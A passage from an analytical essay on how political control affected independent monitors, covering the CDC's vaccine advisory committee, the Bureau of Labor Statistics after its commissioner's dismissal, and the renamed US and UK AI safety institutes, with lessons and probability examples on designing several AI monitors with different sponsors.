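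His complaint that the government neglects injured people has more substance. KFF reports that by June 2025, a federal compensation scheme covering COVID-19 vaccines had received 14,413 claims, decided 4,979 of them and found 115 eligible. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but people who have waited years for a decision have reason to resent the delay, whatever the outcome.

ACIP had few defences. The secretary may appoint and remove its members, and only custom had stopped earlier secretaries from dismissing them all at once. Kennedy's replacements included several critics of COVID-19 vaccines. KFF's *HHS Public Health Policy Actions Under the Trump Administration 2025-2026* (2025) records the loss of other checks. In August 2025 officials excluded medical associations from the working groups that prepare ACIP's recommendations. In December the new members voted to stop recommending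 a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. A month later the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood schedule from 17 to 11 without involving the committee. Federal officials wrote the new schedule by themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The government argued that courts could not review Kennedy's decisions about the committee, but in March 2026 a federal judge suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January schedule (Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026)). He relied on the law that requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced. The government had suggested suspending only enough members to correct the imbalance, but the judge found that the whole appointment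 process was tainted. The government complained in its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the suspensions left the committee with too few members to hold a vote.

The balance rule therefore worked, but it took nine months and did not restore a functioning committee. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the CDC's decisions on vaccines had stopped by late September 2026.

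Political control also extended to the publication of research. The CDC had planned to publish a study in March 2026 showing that COVID-19 vaccination had cut hospital admissions by 55% over the winter. Jay Bhattacharya, who was running the agency, held it back because he objected to its design, although dozens of published studies had already used it. The researchers published the study in another journal in June. *The Straight Shot*, a newsletter from the consumer group CSPI, cites press reports that the administration was considering a new CDC unit that would answer to political leaders and review scientific papers before publication.

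Changes to the monitoring systems themselves are harder to judge. In March 2026 the Food and Drug Administration merged VAERS and its databases for drugs, cosmetics and animal products into one platform (CIDRAP, *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*). In October Kennedy's department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado (2026), *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Supporters can fairly say that doctors fail to report many side effects. A CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, argues that the new system will produce worse evidence.

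Payments for reports could make a vaccine look more dangerous even if the vaccine has not changed. Suppose that 1,000 people fall ill by coincidence in the week after a vaccination. If doctors report 5% of the cases, the system receives 50 reports. If payments raise the reporting rate to 20%, it receives 200. Officials could guard against this by comparing the new reports with the Datalink, which does not depend on anyone deciding to file a report.

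### Who trusted the CDC before and after

Kennedy said that replacing the committee and shortening the schedule would each restore public trust. KFF has asked Americans since 2023 whether they trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines, so his predictions can be tested.

Among Democrats, trust fell from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026, according to KFF (2026). Among Republicans, trust first rose by about ten points, to roughly half, in a poll published a month before Kennedy dismissed the committee (KFF, 2025). Most of that gain was gone by September 2025, and in January 2026 their trust was 43%, close to its 2023 level.

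When a new president took office in early 2025, trust fell somewhat among Democrats and rose somewhat among Republicans, but the rise did not last. The committee's dismissal in June 2025 can't explain all of the decline among Democrats, because their trust had begun to fall before then. Their latest drop, of nine points, could be several points larger or smaller because the sample for each party is small.

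KFF also asked people who had heard about the new schedule how it had affected their trust in federal health agencies. Of these, 53% said they trusted the agencies less and 14% said they trusted them more. Even supporters of Kennedy's movement, Make America Healthy Again, split almost evenly, with 28% trusting the agencies more and 27% less.

Another series, which asks a different question and gives higher figures, shows a similar pattern. Overall trust in the CDC's recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to about half, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*. In that poll, 80% of Republicans approved of what federal health agencies were doing, compared with 14% of Democrats. Yet fewer than half of Republicans trust the CDC on vaccines, so people may approve of what an agency's new leaders do without believing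 what the agency tells them.

The gap in trust between the parties shrank from nearly 50 points in 2023 to 12 in 2026 because Democrats' trust fell toward the Republicans' level. Judging a monitor only by how evenly the parties trust it would make this loss of trust look like a success.

### The jobs figures after August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump said, without giving evidence, that officials had rigged the figures to make him look bad, and he dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

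Revisions like these are routine, though those published that August were unusually large. The bureau surveys roughly 120,000 employers and government agencies, and some answer late. It bases its first published estimate on the answers it has, updates the estimate in each of the next two months, and once a year checks the total against tax records that cover nearly every job. William Beach, who ran the bureau during Trump's first term, called the dismissal groundless and explained that commissioners see the numbers only after the staff have finished them.

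The bureau's record also weakens the charge of partisanship. In August 2024, eleven weeks before a presidential election, it announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000 under a Democratic president, which a bureau trying to help Democrats would have had good reason to delay.

McEntarfer lost her job despite her four-year term, but the bureau kept following its procedures. Her deputy took over, and the next report came out on schedule on 5 September. It showed 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. Four days later the bureau announced that it had probably overcounted the previous year's jobs by 911,000. Staff trying to please the president would hardly have published those figures. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist who had suggested suspending the monthly report, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

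More than a year later the bureau was still publishing dull or disappointing results on a public calendar, such as *Nonfarm employment little changed in September 2026* (2026). People also kept using its figures. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025 partly because job growth had slowed, and the Yale researchers who found no AI disruption in the labour market have relied on the bureau's monthly household survey. Continued use is weaker evidence of trust than a poll, because users may keep relying on figures they have begun to doubt if nothing better exists. But private payroll data were available, and the bureau's users did not switch to them.

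Funding problems have probably harmed the figures more than the dismissal did. Nearly nine in ten of the households approached for the household survey answered it in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. During the government shutdown that autumn, nobody collected the October answers, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since 1948. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are undermining the bureau's ability to produce reliable information. A president who wanted weaker statistics could ask for a smaller budget rather than falsify them.

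### AI institutes that changed their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

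Nobody investigated that charge before the minister acted on it. No law fixed the American institute's name, purpose or leadership, so he could change all three with a press release, without having to show that the institute had done anything wrong. The British government could change its institute just as easily.

Both institutes still exist under their new names and still test advanced models. In 2025 the American centre found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product of the American company OpenAI, which fixed and disclosed them. A few weeks later the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. The administration had asked for scrutiny of Chinese models and presumably welcomed the result. Someone who suspects the government of steering the centre therefore has more reason to trust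 the ChatGPT finding, although outsiders can repeat much of the DeepSeek work using the published methods.

Political control has mainly affected which questions institutes study. An institute that stops studying bias will publish no findings about it, true or false. This kind of change is easy to miss, especially when the remaining work is good. The change isn't complete, since the survey of monitoring that NIST published in March 2026 covers large-scale effects on society. The international network of such institutes has followed its members and dropped "safety" from its name.

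Pollsters don't appear to track trust in these institutes as they do trust in the CDC, but the suspicions have probably changed. Conservatives who feared censorship have less to fear from the renamed American centre, while people who worry about everyday harms have more reason to think it will overlook those harms.

### Real flaws and political control

The table compares the four cases.

| Monitor | Charge | What the evidence supports | What gave way | Trust afterwards |
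|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Raised the alarm for drug makers | Secrecy and poorly managed ties, but no sign of corruption | Secrecy over advisers' names | Unclear; flu vaccination fell in France |
| US vaccine monitoring | Served industry and hid injuries | Few recent conflicts; slow compensation | The advisory committee, then control over some publications | Down sharply among Democrats, with no lasting gain among Republicans |
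| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Rigged the figures against the president | Large but ordinary revisions; falling response rates | The commissioner's job | Users kept relying on the figures |
| US AI institute | Served as cover for censorship | No investigation | Name and remit | Not measured |

A monitor can repair its own flaws, but not damage done by the people who control it. When the WHO published the names, critics lost one of their best arguments. A past flaw also gives the people who control a monitor a respectable reason to step in. Kennedy justified his purge by citing conflicts of interest, much as critics of AI evaluators do, and the old disclosure forms made his case sound better than it was.

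Formal protection from removal made little difference. McEntarfer had a fixed term and ACIP's members could be removed at will, yet all of them lost their posts. The jobs figures survived because hundreds of career employees produce them using published methods on fixed dates. A new commissioner can't quickly change the figures, and an attempt would be visible. ACIP's recommendations depend on the judgement of whoever sits on the committee, and the replacement members issued new advice within weeks.

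This suggests that a monitoring body should keep its measurements separate from its recommendations, so that the staff who count incidents can carry on if politicians or donors replace the people who give advice. Storing data in several places also helps. The health care organisations behind the Vaccine Safety Datalink hold their own records to protect privacy, which also makes it harder for one official to erase or alter them. An AI monitor would lack this protection if it kept all its data on one server run by a government or developer.

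### Several monitors with different sponsors

When the CDC's advice came into doubt, Americans could turn to other sources. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines in August 2025, and obstetricians did the same for pregnant patients. Another journal published the study that Bhattacharya had held back. In the de Beaumont Foundation's *Poll* (2026), 66% of Americans trusted their state's public health agency, 70% trusted their local one, and 50% trusted the CDC.

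Trust in these alternatives had also fallen, from 80% for state agencies and 82% for local agencies a year earlier. Most of those agencies had done nothing to cause the drop, so some of the distrust of Washington had apparently spread to them, just as the *Nature* endorsement made some readers think less of scientists in general.

Suppose three AI monitors each have a 20% chance, independent of the others, of coming under the control of someone with an interest in the result. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.8%, so readers will almost always have an honest one. But there is a 49% chance that at least one is compromised, and a faction can quote whichever monitor it likes.

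Having monitors with different sponsors helps most when the monitors agree. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of harm and consults two monitors like the suspect ones in the earlier table, whose errors are unrelated. There is a 50% chance that the one paid by a safety charity always raises an alarm, and a 50% chance that the one paid by a developer always gives the all-clear. If both raise an alarm, the reader's estimate rises to 87%. If both give the all-clear, it falls to about 3%. If each reports what its sponsor would like, the reports cancel exactly and the estimate stays at 30%.

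Even honest monitors will disagree fairly often. If three monitors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will all agree in only 73% of cases. In the rest, one will contradict the other two by chance, and somebody will call it corrupt or the only brave one. A reader who follows the majority will be wrong less than 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a reader who relies on a single monitor, but few readers of news stories know what the majority found.

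Duplication also costs money. The FDA justified its merged database by saying that the old ones were fragmented, wasted millions of dollars and left blind spots. Those are real drawbacks, and a single database makes it easier for researchers to check whether a drug and a vaccine cause the same side effect. But the FDA and the CDC had run VAERS jointly, and the merged platform belongs to the FDA. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* notes that the announcement received very little attention for a project of its size. Anyone who merges two monitors to save money should weigh the savings against the loss of a second opinion.

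Part of the burden of repeating AI assessments would fall on developers, whose engineers would have to explain the same systems to every team. Three separate assessments on the scale of METR's work at Anthropic would take more than 80 weeks of evaluators' time. Few people can do this work, so each repeat would leave some other system unexamined.

A cheaper arrangement would have each monitor study different systems and repeat a random fifth of the others' work, the share the Gujarat researchers used for their back-checks. If the monitors all defined an incident the same way, they would avoid many of the disagreements that come only from counting different things. But they should not all rely on one source of data. Every team that used Facebook's incomplete figures had the same gap, and more teams would only have made the wrong answer look well confirmed.
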